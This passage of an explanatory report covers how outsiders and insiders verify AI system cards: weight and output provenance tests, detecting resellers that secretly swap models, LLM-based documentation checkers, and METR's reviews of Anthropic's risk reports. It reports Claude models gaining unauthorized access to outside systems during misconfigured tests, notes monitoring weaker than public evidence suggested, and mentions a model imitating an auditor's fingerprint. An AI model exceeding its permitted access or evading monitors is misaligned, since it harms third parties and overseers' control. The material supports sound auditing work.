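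A checker should also look at when the files changed. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. Some of these changes may have been trivial, such as saving the same weights in another format. But if the weights changed after the developer wrote the card, the checker should ask whether the test results are for the old weights or the new ones.

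Version numbers don't help much. Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of changes in major and minor releases, which suggests that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

### Testing the claimed parent

Comparing architectures can't settle a case like Reflection 70B, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have nearly the same one. A checker has to compare the weights. One simple way is to treat matching blocks of weights as lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity, which programs also use to compare texts. Developers normally start training from random weights, so two models trained separately should have a similarity close to zero. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance would typically produce a similarity about 0.0002 above or below zero.

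Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If it adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Even a change as large as the original weights would leave it at about 0.71. The signal therefore weakens with further training but can remain detectable after a great deal of it.

A high similarity score shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which one came first. Other members of the same family may also score highly. To choose between possible parents, the checker can subtract each one's weights from the new model's and see which difference is smallest. The choice of parent can affect which license terms apply.

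The comparison fails if someone reorders a model's internal units, which can change the positions of the weights without changing the model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models began from separate random weights. Under certain assumptions about training, one family of tests gives exact p-values, so the checker can set the false-alarm rate in advance. These tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of models, and still worked after long fine-tuning. A second method can handle reordered units and changes in architecture, but its p-values are not exact.

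A checker who can't get the weights can compare the models' answers instead, but these are weaker evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same next word, and tests whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the method had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Further training can change a model's answers, which makes it harder to recognize the model it was built from. Two models that share no weights can also give similar answers because one learned to imitate the other.

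### Comparing samples from two sources

Most people use the strongest models through an interface that returns only text. Many also buy access from a reseller, which could save money by secretly serving a smaller or quantized model. To detect this, a checker has to compare many answers from the suspect service with many from a trusted copy, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

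Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) called this problem "model equality testing". Their test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, it is:

difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose both services must answer A or B, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the suspect service picks each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.58, two from the suspect service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If both services picked each letter with the same probability, the difference would be zero apart from chance, so the checker has to work out how large a difference chance could produce. For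 longer answers, Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same character.

Their test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against various changes to a model, with an average of 10 samples per prompt. When they applied it to services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Quantization or different settings can also change the answers, so this doesn't mean that 11 services cheated.

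### Newer tests of model substitution

A reseller could make substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that also allows for honest differences in settings. It has four steps:

1. Collect the service's answers to 200 prompts and calculate how surprising each one is to a local copy of the claimed model.
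2. Adjust one setting, the temperature, so that the answers as a group are about as surprising as expected. This removes most of the effect of honest differences, which tend to shift all the answers together.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.
4. Flag the service if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

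The company tested the method on 26 apparently honest services for two open-weight models. It collected 143,955 responses across the whole study. None of these services had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure power, the researchers mixed answers from the claimed model with answers from a substitute. The table shows the power when the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
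|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

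The test is very good at detecting a model from another company but much less reliable at detecting the previous release of the same model. For the combination with 0% power, doubling the requests made no difference, and substituting 25% of the answers raised the power to only 7%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a service isn't using the previous release.

TokenRhythm also ran an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test with short answers. The test had zero power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitute for each claimed model. This is consistent with the earlier 77.4%, because partial substitution is harder to detect and the company set a threshold high enough to tolerate many honest settings. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival test.

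API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use it for a private model such as GPT-6 Astra. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead compares a reseller with the developer's own service. It repeatedly asks both to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Even when asked to choose at random, models give some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ between models. The method uses five questions and 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. It had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models when one model completely replaced another.

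Changing the settings could trigger a warning even when the model was the same. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that text alone isn't enough to tell whether a difference comes from another model, a hidden prompt, a search tool or something else. A warning is therefore a reason to question the reseller, but it doesn't prove that the model was swapped.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose rather than the text they write, and it detected substitution in all 630 pairs tested. A determined reseller might still avoid detection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the fingerprint an auditor expected.

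All of these tests depend on a trusted source. They can show that a reseller's model differs from the developer's, but not that the developer's current model is the one in its system card. Outsiders could partly address this by saving a large set of the model's answers on release day and repeating the questions every month. This could reveal an unannounced update, but not a change made between the safety tests and the release. To help outsiders detect that kind of change, the developer could publish sample answers from the exact version it tested.

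### What would a version number or hash settle?

A version identifier, such as a model name with a date, shows which model a developer means, but only if the developer never reuses it for a different model. If Google's first statement about Deep Think had included the exact version of the base model, the mistake would have been much easier to notice.

A model card can identify the exact weights that the developer tested by including their cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the card includes this hash, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check that they have the same file. For a private model, only someone with access to the weights can make this check, but publishing the hash still commits the developer to a specific file that an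 auditor could ask to see later.

Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Even if the hashes match, the developer may not have run the tests or may have reported them incorrectly.

The hash of the weights also leaves out the rest of the product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could use the same weights file despite their different safeguards. Developers could add hashes or version numbers for the system prompt, filters, tools and default settings, and record when each one changed. They may want to keep some of this secret, and a hash identifies a long system prompt without revealing it.

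In the invented example of Larkspur 2, engineers switched off the chatbot's filter a week before release. The hash of the weights would still have matched. A list of the product's other parts would have shown the change only if someone had updated it or a program had generated it from the running product.

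## How reliable are language models at checking and writing documentation?

A language model can read a 300-page system card in minutes and compare it with documents that few people would have time to read. But in the test closest to this task, the best models missed more than half of the real discrepancies between research papers and their code. Most of a checker's warnings can also be false alarms when true claims greatly outnumber false ones. Developers can use the same models to write documentation, so a complete, well-written card is no longer good evidence that someone prepared it carefully.

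### The steps of an automatic check

Suppose a program is looking for the contradiction in the invented card for Larkspur 2, a chatbot that accepts "text only" but answers questions about photographs. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Collect the card and related documents, and record the version and date of each.
2. Split them into single claims, such as "Larkspur 2 accepts only text."
3. Pair claims about the same subject, such as the one about text and the one about photographs.
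4. Retrieve evidence that could settle the question, such as the surrounding sentences or the product's help page.
5. Judge whether both claims can be true, and whether the evidence supports them.
6. Pass any warning to a person, along with the passages behind it.

A person sees a fault only if each of the first five steps keeps it. If each step keeps 90% of the real faults, and the losses at different steps are unrelated, the checker finds about 59% of them (0.9⁵).

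### Collecting the right document

ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks technology companies' policies, seems to have made a mistake at the first step. Its July 2026 record *Tiered Model Risk Classification System* presents a passage as an excerpt from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In this passage, OpenAI rates each new model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion and autonomous replication, and promises not to deploy any model rated critical.

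OpenAI's published framework contains no such passage. It uses tiers 1 to 3, and its categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control instead. It also lets OpenAI deploy a dangerous model if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and then released it, so anyone who trusted the ConductAtlas record would have concluded that OpenAI had plainly broken its framework, and perhaps California law too.

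The passage resembles the 2023 first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had similar categories and the same four ratings. ConductAtlas captured the page and generated its analysis within the same minute, so a language model may have reproduced the passage from its training data, but this is a guess.

ConductAtlas was probably also tracking the wrong page. Its *Document monitoring timeline* lists the document as eight sentences long in September, but the framework runs to 20 pages. Eight sentences would fit the short web page where OpenAI announced the framework. The timeline has 21 entries from July 6 to September 30, and most of those with a description concern a "Loading…" message, the page title, or links to other articles.

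The service has since corrected some of this. On October 8 it withdrew one of the change records. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the service's own text-extraction software had created the difference. Three days later the service withdrew its latest capture because it "was not the document", and stopped showing the clauses it had published. ConductAtlas now makes no claim that its earlier captures match what OpenAI publishes. The withdrawal notice doesn't explain where the July passage came from.

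The July record also included a cryptographic hash and the label "Hash verified". A hash can show that a saved file hasn't changed, but not that it's the right file. Searching OpenAI's published PDF for the quoted words would have exposed the problem in seconds, and any automatic checker could run the same search for every quotation it reports.

### Splitting documents and pairing claims

Splitting an ordinary model card into claims seems fairly easy. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used GPT-4o mini to split 48 cards from Hugging Face into claims, with a median of 69 per card. Two of the researchers then corrected the lists over three rounds, changing only about 3% of the text.

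A claim can become ambiguous when a program removes it from its context. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could refer to requests for vacation, overtime or purchases. A refusal rate taken from a system card can be just as unclear.

Pairing is harder because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of claims. For n claims, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 policy documents from a local government, which contain 1,755 clauses, or about 1.54 million pairs. A system card with 5,000 claims would have about 12.5 million pairs.

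CLASH, their program, narrows these down before judging any pair carefully. A language model first adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it applies to. For each clause, the program finds the 50 others with the most similar meaning, using sentence embeddings. Similarity alone isn't enough, because most clauses on the same subject agree with each other. The model therefore also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original, and the program ranks the 50 candidates by:

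score = ½ × similarity to the original clause + ½ × similarity to the imaginary contradiction

It keeps the best 25, which leaves about 31,000 pairs for the local government's policies. A small model discards the clearly consistent pairs. Another model call then judges each remaining pair, using the five clauses before and after each clause as context.

Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. This definition is useful because it rules out many false alarms, such as different vacation rules for professors and temporary staff.

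Context improved both the search and the final judgment. Adding the explanatory sentence raised the share of contradictions the search found from 74% to 98%, and showing the final judge the surrounding clauses cut its false alarms from 29 to 5. Letting the judge use search tools over several rounds worked less well than giving it the surrounding text.

Overall, CLASH achieved F1 scores from 0.840 to 0.921 on three collections of documents. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. A model given whole documents and asked to find contradictions scored at most 0.340 in matched comparisons. Sami and colleagues put CLASH's advantage at 23 to 51 points, which doesn't fit these numbers unless CLASH scored below 0.840 in some of the matched comparisons.

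These scores probably overstate how well the program works, because the researchers wrote most of the contradictions in the two policy collections themselves. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations in which 87% of the conflicts were also artificial. But CLASH did find five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in a university's regulations and two in a US Department of Defense personnel manual. The researchers confirmed all five by hand, though nobody knows how many others the program missed.

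Results from another system suggest that real contradictions are harder to find. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a program that compares each new passage with stored ones and asks a language model to judge the similar pairs. On a set of PDF documents, the model caught 78.7% of the conflicts in the pairs it judged, with 95.1% precision. It caught 67.4% of real contradictions from Wikipedia, with a rate of 75.2% for explicit ones and 53.6% for those that required some reasoning. The similarity filter would have discarded 15.8% of the real pairs because the passages in them were worded independently. The filter and the model together would have caught 59.5%.

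### Comparing a document with a real system

A program also has to find the right evidence for each claim. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs match passages to the fields of a model or data card. The best of five models made a correct first choice 63.5% of the time. It was a fairly small open-weight model, so stronger ones may do better. Two programs designed to rank text by relevance were right less than 14% of the time.

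The closest test of the whole task comes from scientific software, because a paper describes its code much as a system card describes a product. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, taken from users' complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce research, and 543 artificial ones that GPT-5 created, mostly by altering code. It excludes ordinary bugs and trivial details, so each discrepancy is a meaningful difference between the described method and the actual one.

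Researchers gave 22 models papers with their code and asked them to list discrepancies between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on real discrepancies, finding 46.7%. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial ones, though it may have had an advantage because it had created them.

The models were best at noticing when a paper described a step that was missing from the code. Larkspur's switched-off filter is a fault of this kind, so a checker with access to the product's code would have a reasonable chance of finding it. The models were worst at noticing when the code contained something important that the paper left out. No sentence in the paper points to the missing information, and most details of a program don't belong in a paper. This suggests that models would also struggle to find omissions in safety documentation.

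Performance also fell as the papers and code got longer. Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, probably because older ones had appeared in their training data. A new system card is a hard case because it can be very long and is never in the training data of a model that already exists.

The models' warnings were usually right. Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined three models' output on 20 papers and combined the confirmed discrepancies with those already known, for a total of 129:

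| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The recall figures are probably too high, because the 129 discrepancies include only those that people or at least one of the three models noticed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that missed discrepancies are especially harmful when people use a model for verification. A reviewer can reject a false warning but gets no sign of a fault the model missed.

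Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is difficult too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal documents in which researchers had corrupted some citations. Models easily caught obvious errors. On the hardest ones, such as a citation to the right case but the wrong part of it, recall ranged from 36.5% to 60.6% for court opinions and from 51.5% to 82.7% for lawyers' briefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 82.7%, but no model combined high recall with few false alarms. Prompts that tied the models more closely to the cited page raised both recall and false alarms.

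Stronger models released since these tests would probably find more faults. The results are therefore a better guide to which faults are hard to find than to how many a model would miss today.

### Contradictions within one document

ContraDoc is an older test of whether a model can find a contradiction without being told where to look. It has 449 documents with one planted contradictory sentence each and 442 with none. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-4o and a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B, in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. None of the four prompting methods they compared was clearly best at recognizing which documents were contradictory. When Llama was prompted to criticize its own answers, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more contradictions. The documents average fewer than 40 sentences, and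 both models are now old.

A model can also correctly say that a document contradicts itself but point to the wrong sentence. Tan and colleagues therefore measured separately whether the model found the right sentence. They improved its results on this measure by removing the sentences it flagged and asking it again, repeating this until it found nothing more. The model then reviewed everything it had flagged and kept only the sentences it still considered inconsistent. This method would suit system cards, where one conspicuous mistake could distract a checker from others.

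### Judging compliance with the EU's AI Act

Models appear to do much better when they only have to judge what a document describes, not whether the description is true. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, such as programs for credit scoring and exam supervision. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the excerpts, with instructions to make about two-thirds of them violate a particular article of the European Union's AI Act.

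Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models did the same, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the experts' median. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best, with a weighted kappa of 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and small differences count less than large ones. It was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. GPT-5 was close behind at 0.849. (The paper credits Gemini with the smallest average error, 0.458 points, but its own table gives GPT-5 0.450.)

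Some models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall. A company that tried several models could easily end up using the one that rated its documentation highest.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure for several raters where 1 is perfect agreement. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches the experts' median rating may still be wrong about the law, which courts have barely begun to interpret.

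Because the systems are fictional, the test also can't measure whether a model would notice a false claim. If a document describes excellent human oversight that doesn't exist, the correct rating in this test is still 5. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write documentation to suit automatic readers.

### Scoring completeness automatically

*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, shows how cheaply a program can score documentation, and how little the scores mean until someone validates them. Its authors, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, scored 50 models for less than $3 in total, using a framework with these weights:

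| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

The text describes 23 subcategories, but the table lists 36. For each subcategory, a program searches the public web through Perplexity, a search company, and collects passages from system cards, blog posts and other pages. Three language models then label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote.

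Searching widely helps because developers don't use consistent headings. In 100 Hugging Face cards, the researchers found information about how to use a model under 97 different section names. A program that looked only for "Intended use" would often report this information as missing when it was under another heading.

The highest-scoring developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%, while most scored below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behavior, 148 of a possible 200.

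xAI's score is surprising. It scored only 14 out of 100 on Stanford's 2025 transparency index, and the Future of Life Institute's experts gave it an F for safety in 2026. The three projects measure different things, and a company can publish detailed cards for its models while disclosing little about its data, labor or internal practices. But the gap is large enough that someone should have compared a sample of the program's labels with human ones. The paper reports no such comparison and doesn't name the three judging models, so nobody can tell how accurate the scores are.

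If the search misses a page, the program will probably record "absent", which looks the same as a real omission. A search can also return a passage about an earlier version of the model, and three judges reading the same wrong passage may well agree.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a company's documents contain 2,000 claims, of which 20 are false. A checker has 60% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the true claims:

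- It catches 0.60 × 20 = 12 false claims.
- It also flags 0.05 × 1,980 = 99 true ones.
- Its precision is 12 ÷ (12 + 99), or about 11%.

Nearly nine out of ten warnings are wrong, even though the checker judges 95% of true claims correctly. The cause is that true claims are so much more common. Reducing the false alarms helps a great deal:

| True claims wrongly flagged | Real warnings | False warnings | Precision |
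|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 99 | 11% |
| 1% | 12 | about 20 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 12 | about 2 | 86% |

Precision of 11% may still be good enough for a reviewer. If each warning takes ten minutes to investigate, all 111 take about 18 hours, while checking every claim would take more than 330 hours. But anyone who published the warnings as findings would make 99 false accusations. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones.

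Of the 1,889 claims that the checker doesn't flag, 8 are false. That is about 0.4%, compared with 1% of all claims, so the absence of a warning is some evidence that a claim is true, but not proof.

The precision figures from *SciCoQA* were much higher than 11%, mainly because the models listed only the few discrepancies that seemed clearest instead of judging every statement in a paper. GPT-5 listed about five per paper, while the 20 papers averaged more than six. A checker that works this way will raise fewer false alarms, but it may stop before it finds an important fault.

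Combining several models can help too. Toma and colleagues used three to look for text in the wrong section of a model card, and flagged a section only if at least two agreed. People confirmed 28 of the 38 warnings, a precision of 74%, although only about 2% of sections had the fault. The models often erred by applying a section's definition too strictly. Nobody reviewed the sections that the models passed, so the recall is unknown, and voting can't catch a fault that all three models miss.

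### Letting a model rewrite or write the card

Toma and colleagues also built two tools that use language models to produce documentation. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under standard headings, and MCGenie writes a new card from a model's files and research paper. They tested both on the same 48 models.

MCTidy was instructed not to add anything, but it put invented or misinterpreted content in about 10% of sections. This was most common in the intended users and ethical considerations sections, where it happened in 15 of 48 cards (31.2%). For intended users, it often added a list such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" that wasn't in the original. In the ethics sections of ten cards, it reused template text by copying the description of what the section should contain. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in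 the original.

These additions were usually vague, and Toma and colleagues consider them easy to find and correct. This holds for someone who has the original card, but a reader who sees only the new version can't tell which sentences the tool invented. The tool also dropped some of the original claims. The median card kept 93.8% of its claims, and the worst kept 47.9%.

MCGenie had a harder task, because the researchers removed the original card before it started. It had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where it found none. According to a jury of language models, 26 of the 48 generated cards (54.17%) were entirely correct, and the others had one to three incorrect sections each.

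No person checked these verdicts. One of the two main jurors was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards, and a section counted as incorrect only if two jurors agreed. The true number of errors could therefore be higher, although some of the problems the jury flagged were unfounded. In two cases, for example, it flagged a citation because the researchers had removed or shortened the cited file.

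About 60% of the errors were claims that didn't match the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% or so were guesses, as when MCGenie inferred one model's language specialty from its name. In a few cases the sources contradicted each other. The paper for the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary size of 250,680, while the model's configuration file gives 250,880. A tool that reported such conflicts to the developer, rather than choosing one number, would be useful for checking documentation as well as writing it.

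### Why a full card is weaker evidence of care

The surveys of Hugging Face cards counted filled sections partly because filling them takes effort. In a 2022 experiment, a Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes to write each detailed card. A language model can now write one much faster, even for a developer who hasn't thought about the risks of the model being documented.

Completeness now barely distinguishes generated model cards from human-written ones. The figures that Toma and colleagues give for each section add up to 512 blanks in the 48 human-written cards and 530 in the generated ones. The comparison was demanding, since the researchers had chosen long human-written cards from popular models. The two sets differed in which sections were blank. Only 7 generated cards left out how developers had prepared the training data, compared with 20 human-written ones, but 25 left out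 the license, compared with 14. MCGenie was also allowed to leave sections blank, and a developer could tell a similar tool to fill them all.

Zhang and colleagues tested card writing on a larger scale, with 2,541 sets of documents, each containing a research paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page. They had ten models write a model card or data card from the paper alone, and measured completeness as the share of fields in a reference card that the new card also filled. Three language models rated the new card's quality from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results for model cards.

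| Model | Completeness | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 78.6% | 4.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.4% | 3.94 |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B-A3B | 64.4% | 3.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 21.6% | 4.28 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.1% | 4.00 |

GPT-5-Mini filled about a fifth of the fields but got a higher quality rating than Gemma, which filled nearly three-quarters. A survey that counted filled sections would have ranked Gemma higher.

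The reference cards came from language models too, which limits what these results can show. Two human annotators rated the finished references about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts. Qwen's lead may also be partly artificial, because the same Qwen model selected the evidence for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges.

When three models drafted the reference cards, their text on ethical considerations was especially similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of information in the sources, not to agreement about the ethics. Models given little specific information tend to produce the same general remarks. Similar wording in two companies' cards may therefore come from similar tools, even if neither company copied from the other.

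Generated documentation can still be better than none, especially for small developers who would otherwise publish nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating it as a draft for a person to review. Citations make that review much easier, because anyone can open the cited file and compare the numbers. Claims about intended users or safety practices often have no file to cite, so the developer has to confirm them personally.

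## What can reviewers with inside access find that outsiders cannot?

Someone who could see the settings of Larkspur's chatbot might discover in minutes that engineers had switched off its filter, but even a perfect checker of published text couldn't. Many of the most important claims in a system card can likewise be checked only against the developer's own records. Anthropic and a few other companies have let outside reviewers see some of their records, and the published reviews are the best evidence so far of how well public safety documents match private ones.

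### Which record would settle the claim?

| Claim in a document (invented examples) | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The test ran without internet access | Transcripts of the test, and the test computer's network settings |
| The score comes from 200 attempts by the released version | Run logs with the model version, date and result of each attempt |
| A filter screens every reply | Deployment settings, with the date of each change |
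| The test questions were not in the training data | Records of the training data and of any filtering |
| The safety team approved the release | Dated approvals and minutes, plus interviews with the team |

Interviews are most useful for explaining what the other records show. At Larkspur, the settings would show when the filter was turned off, and an interview might reveal that nobody told the person writing the card. That would be good evidence of a mistake rather than deception. But employees forget things and may want to protect their company, so a reviewer should look for a dated record that supports what they say.

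In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the open internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the company had overlooked until August, when it was preparing material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

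A card that described these tests as offline would have been wrong, even though its writer would have had good reason to think they were. Outside review also helped before the reviewers read anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records for them.

Developers can be wrong about their own safeguards too. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) and revised its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks. During those months, an employee could have sincerely told a reviewer that the safeguard was fully in place, and only the deployment records could have shown otherwise.

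### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is unusually easy to review because it breaks its argument into numbered claims. The section on misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harmful things undetected), and the second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

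*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one. The three METR researchers assessed the section in October, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

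If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, that conclusion may stop being true when a more capable model arrives. Anthropic has released newer models since July.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have discovered this, because the published evidence could give a better impression than the full evidence without anything in the text being false or inconsistent.

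The withheld examples don't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Details of a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker, so a developer can have a good reason to remove them. But it can still tell readers that the full evidence is less favorable. Reviewers could state, for each important redaction, whether it makes the public version look better or worse.

METR's review had two large limits. The team wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The team also saw Anthropic's private report but not the transcripts and logs behind it, so it could compare the private report with the public one but couldn't check whether the private report was accurate.

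Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, which did not alter the conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows.

### More access, less published evidence

METR got much deeper access for a second investigation, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data such as performance metrics, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

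This investigation offers a clear example of a public claim that looks different beside the private version. Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

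The two versions are consistent, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the public sentence left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

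The investigation also shows why reviewers need to be careful with staff testimony. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Both estimates could be right, because an employee who writes code much faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

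Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still give its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

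METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic had mixed results. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the report's evidence was "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

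METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

### Checking a random sample of claims

These reviews judge whether an argument as a whole is convincing. To estimate how accurate a long document is, a reviewer can instead check a random sample of its claims against the developer's records.

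If a share p of the claims is false, the probability that n randomly chosen claims are all true is approximately:

probability of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a document's claims are false, the probability that 59 randomly chosen claims are all true is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The probability is even lower if more than 5% are false, so a reviewer who finds that all 59 are true can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the document's claims are false.

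| Claims checked, all true | Share of false claims ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% or more |
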